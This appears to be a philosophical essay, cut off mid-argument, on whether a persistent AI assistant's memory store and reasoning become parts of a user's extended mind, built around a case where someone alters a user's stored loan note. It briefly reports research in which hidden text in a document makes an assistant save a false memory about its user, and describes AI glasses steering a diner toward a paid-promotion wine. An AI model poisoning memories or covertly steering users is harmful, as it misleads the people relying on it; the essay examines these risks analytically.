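# AI assistants as parts of their users' extended minds

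## The extended mind, persistent assistants and personal boundaries

According to the extended mind thesis, things outside the body, such as a notebook or a phone, can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in her thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in 1998, and philosophers have argued about it since, often using a paper notebook as the example. A persistent assistant is an AI assistant that keeps information about one user between sessions and uses it in later answers. It is a harder example than a notebook because it draws conclusions for its user as well as storing facts, and because it belongs to a company.

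Suppose Ruth has used the same persistent assistant for two years. It stores her appointments and past decisions, along with her reasons for those decisions, because she forgets the reasons first. In March she turns down a lender's offer of a loan on her flat, and the assistant records "loan declined, early-repayment fee too high". Over the summer, someone changes the note without her knowledge to "loan postponed until autumn, terms fine". In October the lender writes again. Ruth no longer remembers the fee and asks the assistant whether to accept. It bases its answer on the altered note, and she signs.

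Between March and October, the only change inside Ruth's head was ordinary forgetting. Did the person who edited the note alter something she owns, or alter her? The edit resembles slipping a forged letter into her filing cabinet if the note is her property, but it looks more like surgery if the note is part of her memory. The case doesn't specify whether the editor was a stranger, a relative with her password, or the provider, the company that runs the assistant and can change, read or withdraw it.

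### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the falling blocks of the video game Tetris. A player has to judge whether a block will fit a slot. She can rotate it in her imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds for a quarter turn, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. These figures come from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who also found that players often press the button to find out whether a block fits, not only to place it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They expect the reader to count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and ask what makes the button different. Its position outside the skull can't be the answer, because whether that position matters is the point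 in dispute.

Their general rule, which later writers call the parity principle, is about what a process does, regardless of where it happens. If some part of the world helps a person solve a problem, and we would accept without hesitation that the same process was part of her thinking if it went on in her head, then it is part of her thinking.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, like problem-solving, can extend outside the head. They compare two characters, Inga and Otto. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there. Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Philosophers call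 a belief that someone holds without currently thinking about it a standing or dispositional belief, and most of anyone's beliefs are of this kind at a given moment. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also had this standing belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry was already there and available for him to act on.

Clark and Chalmers reject the obvious reply that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and learned the street when he read it. They object that this adds a step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and that nobody explains Inga's actions by adding a belief about what her memory contains. They also deny that Otto lacks the belief just because someone could take the notebook away, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain and she still has her beliefs. Otto does have to use his eyes, but so does the Terminator of the film, who recalls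 facts as text displayed in his visual field. If Otto and the notebook form one system, information moves within that system when he reads the page.

In a variation that matters for Ruth, Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, but some time ago he wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two men have different beliefs. If that is right, editing a note can change what a person believes without changing her body.

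Much written information does not count as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, 2024) discusses these under the label "trust+glue", and they are called the trust-and-glue conditions here for readability.

1. Regular use: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where its contents would be relevant.
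2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: on finding an entry he accepts it without further checking.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They hold the fourth only tentatively, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or, as it happens, through memory tampering.

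Suppose Ruth's assistant meets the first three conditions. The edit then removed her belief about the fee, which she had held since March, whether or not the fourth condition is also required. She gained a false belief in its place only if the fourth condition is not required, because she never accepted the altered note. Clark and Chalmers raise the same puzzle when they ask whether Otto would believe what a tamperer had written in his notebook, and they decline to give a categorical answer.

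The conditions can be met to different degrees, so a resource can be more or less clearly part of someone's mind. The contents of a personal organiser that its owner often forgets to consult count less clearly among her beliefs. For most people, the internet of 1998 fails several of the conditions, though certain files on their own computers might meet them. Clark and Chalmers also allow that other people, such as a partner, a waiter who knows one's favourite meals, an accountant or a secretary, can be part of one's extended mind, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. The secretary is probably the paper's closest example to a persistent assistant, since a secretary also sorts and interprets incoming information. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025), a short piece in *Nature Communications*, describes building hybrid thinking systems from biological and non-biological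 resources as basic to human nature.

Near the end of the 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers suggest in a single sentence that interfering with a person's surroundings may, in some cases, have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person". They do not develop the idea.

### Part of a mind, or an influence on it

The main rival view is embedded cognition. Its defenders, among them the philosopher Robert Rupert, accept nearly every fact in Otto's story and agree that people lean heavily on notebooks and phones and think differently because of them. But they hold that the mind stays inside the body, and that the notebook acts on it and supports it without being part of it. Clowes and colleagues describe the difference as one between constitution and causation. The extended mind theorist thinks the entry in Otto's notebook is part of what his belief is made of, as a neuron is, while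 the embedded theorist thinks the entry is only one of the causes of what he comes to believe.

Both views predict that the altered note leads to a different answer and the different answer to a signature, so observing Ruth's behaviour in October will not separate them. They disagree about where the damage lies. The embedded theorist says that someone corrupted a tool that then misled Ruth, while the extended mind theorist says that the damage was done when the note changed, before she asked anything.

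Treating an assistant as part of the user's mind can also count against the user. Clowes and colleagues imagine a recruitment consultant, Janet, who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate when assessing candidates. If the system is a tool, attention falls on its developer, but if it has become part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions look like hers, since people normally answer for what their own minds produce. By the same reasoning, Ruth might have a stronger complaint against whoever edited her note, but also more responsibility for what her assistant concludes. Critics of the extended mind view say that depending on something, however closely, never makes it part of you.

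### How a persistent assistant works

Clowes and colleagues also update the Otto example by replacing his notebook with a portable device that keeps its contents online, so that anyone with access to the online store can read his standing beliefs remotely. Ruth's situation is close to this, but a language model may write the entries as well as read them, and she mostly sees what the model produces from them rather than the entries themselves.

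The process has three steps. The assistant writes a note to the memory store, which is the collection of saved notes and past conversations it can draw on. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant. It then generates an answer from the request and the retrieved notes together. The model's own parameters, the numbers fixed in training, need not change at any point; all that is particular to Ruth can sit in the store as text. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the steps into two formulas. For the writing step:

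$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

Here $M$ is the memory store, $U$ is what the user supplies (her question plus any attached document or web page), and $W$ is the writing mechanism, which looks at both and produces new notes. The updated store $M'$ is the old store with the new notes added. In a later session the user supplies something new, $U'$, and the answer $y$ is

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

where $R$ picks notes out of the store and $G$ is the language model generating text. Many systems retrieve by similarity of meaning, so a question about a loan brings back notes about loans. In Ruth's case the March conversation is $U$ and the note about the fee is the output of $W$. Someone then changes that entry in $M'$. In October $R$ works correctly and fetches the note about the loan, and $G$ works correctly and reasons from it. Ruth has handed over a piece of judgement as well as a piece of memory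 (delegated reasoning, when the user goes on to act on the result), and one false entry spoils both.

The writing mechanism can be the model that Ruth talks to or a separate program. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that some assistants write notes by calling a memory tool during the conversation, while others use a separate program that reads the exchange and selects what to keep. The attached document in $U$ can also affect the notes, because $W$ reads it along with Ruth's own words. The same researchers showed that text hidden in a document can cause an assistant to save a false note about the user.

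Their first formula only adds notes, but current products also revise them. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that goes through many of a user's ChatGPT conversations and writes an up-to-date set of notes from them. Once the trip is over, for example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that she went there in July 2026. The revisions are meant to keep notes current, and this one is an improvement. But it also means the product can change a stored note in normal operation without its owner asking, so Ruth's note could become wrong without any intruder.

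### What users can see, edit and delete

In late 2026 the providers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep users' notes on their own servers and give users views of them that differ in how much they include. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says users can see a list of everything Claude has stored about them, arranged by topic. The entries are short files that users can read, edit or delete one at a time, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic's August announcement of the current design. Health, religion, politics and similar subjects are left out unless the user opts in. ChatGPT offers a summary that users can correct, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that this high-level view may omit details, and that the list of sources shown under an answer may not include every factor that shaped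 it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says Gemini users can also add to, correct and delete from a summary, though eligibility varies. When the feature began rolling out in November, Google limited it to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the country.

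Deleting a fact can take more than one step, because it may be stored in several places. If a Claude user deletes a conversation, the notes made from it remain until she deletes those as well. ChatGPT's saved memories also remain after the chats they came from are deleted, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but leaves the source in place. Even if a user deletes her activity, Google keeps any chats that human reviewers have read, disconnected from her account, for up to three years.

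On Gemini, Ruth might find out that her note had changed, since Keverenge reports that the memory summary comes with a history of changes. ChatGPT has version history for saved memories on some plans. With Claude, she could open the file and read the altered text, but if she used it through an employer's Enterprise plan, the audit log would not help, because it does not record individual members' memory edits. All of these controls require her to look. The third trust-and-glue condition describes a user who accepts what comes back without checking, so the better Ruth fits the description of an extended mind, the less likely she is to use them.

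### Why safety proposals need to know where a person ends

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that AI systems should respect people's boundaries. A boundary, also called a "membrane", is whatever approximately separates the inside of a person or other living system from the rest of the world. The online essay *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gives as examples a bacterium's membrane, a nation's borders, and a human being who filters the information entering and leaving her mind. The proposal is attractive partly because nobody has to work out what the protected party wants. One can leave a bacterium's membrane intact without a theory of its preferences, and the researcher Andrew Critch, whom the essay quotes, aims to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". The proposal promises only a minimum, since someone whose boundary holds stays safe and keeps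 control over what is inside it but may get nothing else she wants.

Whether the edit to Ruth's note crossed her boundary depends on where that boundary lies. In a long reply under the essay, one commenter argues that ordinary speech does not cross a person's boundary, because it arrives through the senses, as information usually does, but that a sound loud enough to cause damage would. (The commenter calls advertising a weak point of the concept.) By this argument, if Ruth's boundary is her skin, nothing crossed it when she read the false information on a screen. If her boundary includes the memory store, the edit crossed it without passing through her senses. An AI system ordered never to cross a person's boundary could make the edit in the first case but not in the second, so whoever writes that order needs a view about where Ruth's boundary lies.

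The essay proposes Markov blankets as the mathematical form of a boundary, and Critch's formal definition builds on them. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. For example, suppose a guard in a windowless room watches a yard on a monitor and writes the weather in a log. Rain in the yard makes "rain" in the log more likely, but if you already know what the monitor showed, learning the actual weather won't help you predict what the guard wrote. The monitor is a Markov blanket between the guard and the yard. If the guard also has a switch that opens the yard gate, the blanket must include the switch, because it carries influence from him to the yard. A person's blanket would consist of her perceptions, through which the world affects her, and her actions, through which she affects the world.

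Real blankets leak, and conditional mutual information measures by how much. It is the number of bits that one variable tells you about another when you already know a third, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In symbols,

$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$$

with $H(X \mid Z)$ standing for the uncertainty left about $X$ once $Z$ is known. Let rain and dry weather be equally likely, and let the monitor be a poor one that shows the right weather three times in four. If the guard copies down what he sees, his log gives a reader who has not seen the monitor about 0.19 bits about the weather. A reader who has seen it gains nothing further from the log, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Now let a colleague telephone the guard with the true weather, and let him write that down. The reader who has seen the monitor is still uncertain about the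 weather, by about 0.81 bits, and the log removes all of that uncertainty. Those 0.81 bits went round the monitor.

If the monitor stands for a system's perception, the telephone call stands for infiltration, in which outside information reaches the system's interior or actions without passing through its perception. In exfiltration, information leaves the interior without passing through the system's actions, as when someone reads Ruth's notes without her knowledge.

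Suppose, finally, that the person at Ruth's memory store tosses a fair coin and rewrites the note only if it lands heads. Until Ruth next asks about the loan, the amount of infiltration depends on where the boundary is drawn. If it surrounds only her body, infiltration is zero, because nothing inside carries information about the coin. If it also includes the memory store, infiltration is one bit, because the note reveals how the coin landed and nothing she has seen or heard does.

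## Whether stored memories and delegated reasoning meet the conditions for being part of a mind

The coin toss got inside Ruth only if her memory store is part of her, and the trust-and-glue conditions are the obvious test of whether it is. But Clark and Chalmers wrote those conditions for Otto's paper notebook, which holds only what he puts in it. A persistent assistant keeps notes, reasons when its user asks a question, and does some things unasked, such as revising its notes in the background or suggesting a reply to an email. There is no reason to expect the test to give the same result for all of these.

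The philosopher Brie Gertler gives a reason to treat memory and reasoning separately by distinguishing two arguments in the 1998 paper. The first is that a processing device outside the brain can be part of someone's mind, such as a calculator the person keeps clipped on and always uses. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain, as Otto's supposedly do. The trust-and-glue conditions belong to the argument about beliefs, so they fit notes better than reasoning.

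For a user like Ruth, who consults her assistant constantly and rarely doubts it, the results come out roughly like this:

| Condition | Memory store | Reasoning on request | Unprompted activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of question she always brings to it | No, it runs whether or not she uses it |
| Easy access | Mostly | Yes | To the results only |
| Automatic endorsement | Usually | Only if she doesn't check | Only once a result reaches her |
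| Past endorsement | For most entries | No | No |
| Verdict | Most entries pass | Fails as belief, may pass as a process | Fails, except perhaps for well-timed reminders |

### The memory store

Ruth consults her assistant whenever a past decision matters, so she easily meets the condition of regular use. Her access is a little less direct than Otto's, because he reads his own handwriting, while she usually sees her notes inside an answer that the model has composed. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users who want more detail than their summary gives to "just chat with the model", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. This indirectness probably doesn't count against the store, because Inga also recalls the museum's address without being able to inspect the trace in her brain that holds it.

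Users are also likely to endorse the notes automatically, because the notes are mostly about their own lives. Few people would fact-check a reminder that they turned down a lender in March, and someone who relied on the note instead of their own memory may have nothing to check it against.

Past endorsement is a harder condition to meet, because Otto writes his own entries and users of persistent assistants mostly don't. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 notes from donated ChatGPT records. They searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, about 4%. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where over 95% of entries were not explicitly requested. A keyword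 search will miss some people who wanted a note and didn't say so, but too few to change the conclusion. Both samples predate the background process that OpenAI announced in June 2026, which relies on requests even less.

These figures are weaker evidence against the store than they seem. Inga never instructed her brain to remember that the museum is on 53rd Street, but nobody concludes from this that she doesn't believe it. Clark and Chalmers tentatively require that the person once consciously accepted the information and that the entry exists because she did. Ruth's original note meets both conditions. She said that the fee was too high, and the assistant recorded it because she said it.

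The more relevant figure is the share of notes that came directly from what the user had told ChatGPT, which Dash and colleagues judged to be 84%. About one note in six therefore goes beyond what the user said. Zaman and Hoque describe how the system can condense passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. If Ruth complained of sleeping badly one week and the store then recorded that she has insomnia, she never accepted that claim, so her acceptance can't be the reason it is in the store.

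Each entry in the store therefore has to be judged separately. Most entries meet all four conditions for a user who relies on them. Inferred entries and the altered note about the loan qualify only if past endorsement isn't required.

### Reasoning on request

Suppose Ruth asks whether she could still afford the loan if interest rates rose by two points, and the assistant works out that she couldn't. She asks such questions often and gets answers in seconds, so the assistant's reasoning meets the conditions of regular use and easy access. It doesn't meet the condition of past endorsement, because the conclusion did not exist until she asked.

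That failure should not count for much, since Ruth's own inferences also produce conclusions she has never accepted before. But it does show that the answer was not among her standing beliefs. Otto's entry was in the notebook before he opened it, whereas the store did not contain the conclusion that Ruth couldn't afford the loan before she asked. One could reply that people believe many things they have never considered, such as that no elephant fits in a teacup. But if everything Ruth would accept on asking counted as her belief, she would already believe a large share of what the model can produce. This is a version of the objection that philosophers call cognitive bloat.

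Perhaps she endorsed the method in the past, rather than each answer. A person learns to trust a calculator and then accepts each new result without a separate decision. The comparison is imperfect because a language model's reliability, unlike a calculator's, varies with the question. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, report that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1802, while Google's search gave 1503. Models have improved greatly since then, but a wrong answer still reads much like a right one. Heersmink and colleagues want users to match their trust to how trustworthy the system is. They think this is difficult, partly because users cannot see how the model reached its answer and partly because the conversation flows so smoothly that users stop noticing the tool.

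The problem is more serious for moral reasoning. *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI for human enhancement, discusses the worry that when a man called Theodore relies on an AI adviser, his decisions are not authentically his. One possible answer is that the device has become part of his mind, so when it reasons about ethics, he does too. But if automatic endorsement is the test, this answer works only if Theodore accepts moral verdicts without question, which is close to the original worry. The essay also mentions a "Socratic" adviser, which would prompt him to work out better opinions for himself. This avoids the worry mostly because Theodore would still do the reasoning in his own head.

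### What the assistant does unprompted

The background process that revises Ruth's notes fails the trust-and-glue conditions. She doesn't use it in any ordinary sense, because it runs on the provider's schedule, she has access only to its results, and she cannot endorse a revision she hasn't seen. A revised note can still meet the conditions later if she reads and accepts it, just as Otto might adopt an entry that a nurse had written for him.

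Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) argue in *The Intercepted Self* that assistants increasingly "intercept" their users' initiatives, meaning that they anticipate what a user would do and do it first. They start from Gabriel and colleagues' definition of an assistant as a system that plans and carries out actions on the user's behalf and in line with her expectations. Schiller and colleagues turn this into the condition that the user should be able to recognise what the assistant did as something she would or could have done herself.

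This could substitute for past endorsement, but only weakly. Ruth could have signed the loan agreement herself, and in October she did. Her recognising an action as the sort of thing she does is little evidence that it came from her. Schiller and colleagues also observe that a human secretary has a position and a life of her own, whereas the assistant exists only in relation to its user's situation. This makes the assistant look less like a second person, but it doesn't show that the assistant is part of Ruth.

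### The endorsement dilemma

The automatic endorsement condition has an awkward result for delegated reasoning. The assistant's answers count as part of Ruth's mind only if she accepts them without checking. Since the answers are sometimes wrong, a sensible user checks them, so the assistant counts as part of a credulous user's mind but not a sensible user's. The blog essay *Reclaim your extended mind* shows how easily a trusting user can meet the condition. It calls the thesis "almost a perfect fit" for AI workspaces and agents, and treats automatic endorsement as satisfied because the writer tends to trust them to do the right thing.

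In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept the awkward result that a language model someone uses well fails Clark and Chalmers's conditions, and is "consulted, not extended". They cite evidence that language models express high confidence whether or not they are right, and they regard automatic endorsement, which Clark and Chalmers require, as the main way human-AI teams fail. The calibration studies they cite mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, but their argument requires only that some errors remain and that users can't spot them at a glance.

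If these conditions are right, any feature that helps users catch mistakes, such as a list of sources, tends to stop the assistant from counting as part of the user's mind. And if being part of a mind brings moral protection, the least careful users would get the most protection.

Defenders of the extended mind can reply that people don't automatically accept everything they remember either. Someone may remember locking the front door and still go back to check. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, a normal man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. It would be strange to say the names are not in Dotto's memory, but he seems not to believe that the woman in front of him is called, say, Maria. If so, automatic endorsement is a condition for believing something, and a state or process can be part of a mind without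 being automatically endorsed.

That fits Gertler's division of the 1998 paper. Clark and Chalmers's example of reasoning outside the head is the Tetris player, and nothing in it requires her to trust the rotated block. If she doubted what she saw and rotated it again, the rotation would be just as much a part of her thinking. Likewise, the assistant's calculation about interest rates could be part of how Ruth thinks about the loan even if she checks the figures afterwards, and the conclusion would become her belief only when she accepted it. This seems the best way out of the dilemma. Its weakness is that it leaves only the parity principle for deciding which outside processes count, and an accountant's letter might then qualify as easily as an assistant.

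A second group of replies drops the first-wave test of whether an outside resource does what a brain process would do. These accounts, which the philosopher John Sutton called the "second wave" of extended mind theory, focus on how well the inner and outer parts work together, and they allow for differences between the two. Robert Wilson and Clark, quoted in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, describe the two contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". Richard Menary's version, cognitive integration, emphasizes how people manipulate outside resources with their bodies, as when someone works out a sum on paper. In 2015, Richard Heersmink proposed a set of dimensions of integration, each a matter of degree. They include how information flows between person and artefact, how reliable and durable the artefact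 is, how much the person trusts it, how well it fits her individually, how little she notices it in use, and how much it has changed her own abilities.

Ruth's assistant scores well here. Information flows in both directions, the notes suit only her, and after two years she has probably stopped trying to remember her own reasons. Checking an answer lowers her trust score a little but doesn't disqualify the assistant, so the dilemma is much weaker. It regains some force because checking also lowers the score for going unnoticed in use, since a user who stops to check notices the tool.

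In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) argue that this dimension is misleading when the artefact is an AI system. Their example is a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's swing. She feels uninterrupted flow, as she would with a good ordinary racket, but the smart racket is anticipating her and altering the stroke on a scale she isn't aware of. When a player doesn't notice a passive tool, that suggests the tool is responding to her alone, but the same inference doesn't hold for the smart racket. They make a similar point about individual fit. Otto tailored his notebook to himself, whereas the provider of Ruth's assistant does much of the tailoring for her and may also tailor the assistant to the provider's own purposes.

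Clark's practical reply, according to *Doom Researching* (2026), is "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical habits for making sure that the thinking people hand over helps their own thinking and doesn't degrade it. On this view, people should be as discerning about what they let AI do for them as about what they let into their heads, and should learn what to trust and when instead of trusting or checking everything. *Doom Researching* contrasts a researcher who uses AI to look up a reference or convert a unit with one who uses it to decide which questions matter and what to conclude. The first can easily trust the AI, but the second may have little independent judgement left for deciding what to trust.

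Some evidence suggests that people supervise different tasks differently. *The collaboration code*, a July 2026 analysis of conversations about job tasks, found that when users guided the AI step by step, they made less use of "extended thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. The study suggests that some users show trust by stepping back and others by staying involved, but it notes that the pattern may simply reflect what the tasks demand.

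If automatic endorsement means accepting answers by default and becoming suspicious when something looks wrong, an assistant that a careful user trusts selectively would qualify. People treat their own memories in roughly this way. This habit would not have saved Ruth, because "terms fine" gave her no reason for suspicion. But a brain has the same weakness, since false memories usually feel like true ones.

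### A test case built from Clark's writings

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, put the extended mind question to an unusual subject: the AI itself. They built Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy with the help of an outside store of his writings. The store held 58 publications, nearly a million words, which they cut up in two ways, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections. A separate model turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, an app converts the question in the same way and computes its distance from every piece:

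$$d(q, c) = \sum_{i=1}^{1536} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

where $q$ is the list for the question and $c$ the list for the piece. The app then pastes the 20 nearest paragraphs, or the 5 nearest sections, into a prompt together with the question, and sends the whole thing to the language model, in this case GPT-3.5.

The researchers asked the model 20 questions with each kind of retrieval and without retrieval. Without retrieval and with ChatGPT's default instruction, it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. With retrieval, it identified him as the man with the notebook. It answered a further question, about Clark's cat Lolo, correctly when it retrieved paragraphs but not when it retrieved sections, because the numbers representing a long section captured the relevant detail less clearly than those representing a single paragraph. A fact can therefore be in any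 assistant's memory store without being easily accessible, depending on how the provider divided the text.

An unexpected test result raised what Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. When they turned retrieval off but told the model to impersonate Clark, it answered some of the questions nearly as well as it had with retrieval, evidently because its training data included Clark's ideas. Otto's notebook, by contrast, supplies information his brain lacks. To the extent that the app retrieved information the model already contained, it is doubtful that the store extended anything.

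Smart and colleagues begin their answer with a variation on Inga. Suppose she remembers the museum's address but keeps a notebook anyway, and on this occasion looks the address up. The entry then guides her just as it would guide Otto, so it seems irrelevant that she could have managed without it. Likewise, someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still use pen and paper, and extended mind theorists then count the paper as part of her calculation. It would matter, however, if Inga read the entry and then ignored it. Smart and colleagues have some evidence that the model used its notes. When asked about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle about why creatures that try to avoid surprises don't just stay in a dark room, the model connected it with Clark's work on the predictive brain only when it had retrieval. The researchers add that the question of whether the model needed its notes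 wouldn't arise for a philosopher whose work was too obscure to be in its training data.

The agency problem proved harder. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to visit the museum, and he changes his route because of what he reads. In Digital Andy, the app receives the question, searches the store, assembles the prompt, calls the language model and collects the answer, so the model does not consult the store itself. The model could be called part of the app's extended processing as easily as the reverse.

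When the researchers raised the difficulty with Digital Andy, the discussion turned to a case in which someone called George retrieves information for Otto. They grant that Otto might still have the belief if George acts at Otto's request, or watches him closely enough to anticipate what he needs. But the app has no such relationship with the model, so they conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system. They note in a footnote that they disagree about how much the agency problem matters, and that this is the lead author's view. They think that systems with active retrieval, where the model decides when to consult the store, largely avoid both problems. In the method they describe, the model judges whether it could answer well from its own parameters, and searches only if it couldn't.

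Smart and colleagues ask about the model, not the person using it, so applying these problems to Ruth goes beyond their paper. Her own memory hardly makes the note redundant, since by October she has forgotten the fee. Even if she had half remembered it, the argument about Inga implies that the note would still count as long as she acted on it. The overlap between her notes and the model's general knowledge matters more. The model could advise her from its general knowledge of loans without using anything it had retrieved about her. Her notes would then play no part in the advice, however much she relied on the assistant. In the story they do play a part, since changing the note changed the advice.

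Ruth does better than Digital Andy on agency. She asks the question and acts on the answer. Software retrieves the answer, but at her request, like George. A reminder that appears just as the lender's email arrives might also pass, if the assistant is tracking what she needs. Background revision of her notes fits neither case, because nothing she is trying to do triggers it.

Brains also do a great deal unasked. Sleep helps to consolidate memories, and nobody starts that process on purpose, so the parity principle might seem to count OpenAI's "dreaming" as well. Clark could reply that human thinking stays centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it. In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, he writes that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". A sleeping brain is part of that core, unlike a program on a company's server. But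 the word "currently" allows that this could change. The more an assistant initiates, the less clearly its user is the most active element. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* also discusses "human-extended machine cognition", in which a person would be the extension. A user who spends her day approving steps that her assistant has already prepared might be closer to that than to Otto.

### AI extenders

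Some philosophers prefer introducing new concepts to loosening the old conditions. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed the "AI extender" in 2019. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a cognitive extender that uses AI and gives its user a new cognitive capability. Unlike a delivery robot, an extender is not autonomous, but the hybrid system it belongs to is autonomous as a whole. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write the extended agent formed by an agent $A$ and an extender $E$ as $A[E]$, and a collective of two parties working together as $A+E$.

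Telakivi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who always has her AI navigation app on. She has become very good at getting around the city with it, but would have almost no navigation skill without it. She doesn't question the app's directions when everything seems to be going well, which suggests that she would if it sent her towards a river. The endorsement dilemma seemed to rule out this kind of selective trust. Margondai and colleagues recommend the concept because it doesn't require automatic endorsement, and because it draws attention to risks that notebooks don't pose, such as users losing their own skill or being manipulated through the extender.

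For a persistent assistant, the important requirement is that the extender not be autonomous. Reasoning on request meets this requirement reasonably well, because Ruth sets the question and uses the answer to make her own decision. An assistant that pursues a goal for hours and chooses its own steps looks more like the second party in $A+E$, so the same product could be an extender for one task and a collaborator for another. Telakivi and colleagues also warn that a device can be part of someone's thinking without being part of her as an agent, which depends on further questions such as whether she is in control or someone is manipulating her.

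### Midtended cognition

According to Telakivi and colleagues, an AI extender can affect any stage of an action, from forming the intention to carrying it out. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo concentrate on cases where the system helps to form the intention. Suppose you are telling colleagues that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but you can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague suggests "too abstruse," and you agree. You already held that opinion but hadn't managed to put it into words, and you made the suggestion your own. A generative AI system can now supply the word as the colleague did.

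They call this "midtended" cognition because it lies between an intention that comes from within and a process that extends into outside materials. By their definition, midtention occurs when a generative system's contributions become constitutive of an agent's intentional making of a product, while the agent keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it. The agent has to adopt what the system offers as part of what she is doing, not just work alongside it.

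Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo then place such processes on two scales. Width measures how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed, to the whole document and the papers around it, to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth measures how finely the person's and the system's contributions are combined. At the shallow end, the system delivers a finished product or a complete unit such as a paragraph. At deeper levels it contributes single words or notes, then letters and movements, and at the deepest it would connect with the body or the brain. Midtention is in the middle of the depth scale. They count exchanges of complete units as conversation, and they put many current uses of generative AI in that category, including chats with ChatGPT.

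Two years of notes make Ruth's assistant wide but no deeper. When she asks about the loan and gets a paragraph of advice, she is conversing with a well-informed partner. If she starts typing a reply to the lender, "Thank you for getting in touch, I would like to", and the assistant offers "accept", it contributes mid-sentence, possibly before she has made up her mind. That would be midtention if she takes the word as her own.

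The definition's weak point is the sense of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who wants a fresh white wine with her fish and hesitates over the name. Her AI glasses whisper "Txakoli Generative", and she orders it. She has liked it before, and might have picked it herself had she noticed it on the list. Two other wines would have suited her equally well, but the producer of this one had paid for promotion through the glasses. She feels that the choice was hers, and under the definition it was midtended. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that this feeling doesn't guarantee the choice was authentically hers. Midtention therefore describes how a system can help form an intention, but it can't settle whether the resulting intention belongs to the user, to the company behind the system, or partly to each.

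## Whether a separate, shared, company-run system can be part of one person

Ruth's memory store meets most of the trust-and-glue conditions, but it sits on a company's computers, and the model that reads it also answers millions of other people. Some critics would say it wouldn't be part of her mind even if it met every condition.

### Depending on something without containing it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), begin with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Being coupled, in this debate, means being in close causal contact. They accuse Clark and many others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy". Applied to Ruth, the charge goes like this:

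1. Ruth consults her assistant constantly, reaches it easily and trusts it. These facts describe how the two are connected.
2. A close connection doesn't make one thing part of another. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.
3. So Ruth's reliance on the assistant doesn't show that it is part of her mind.

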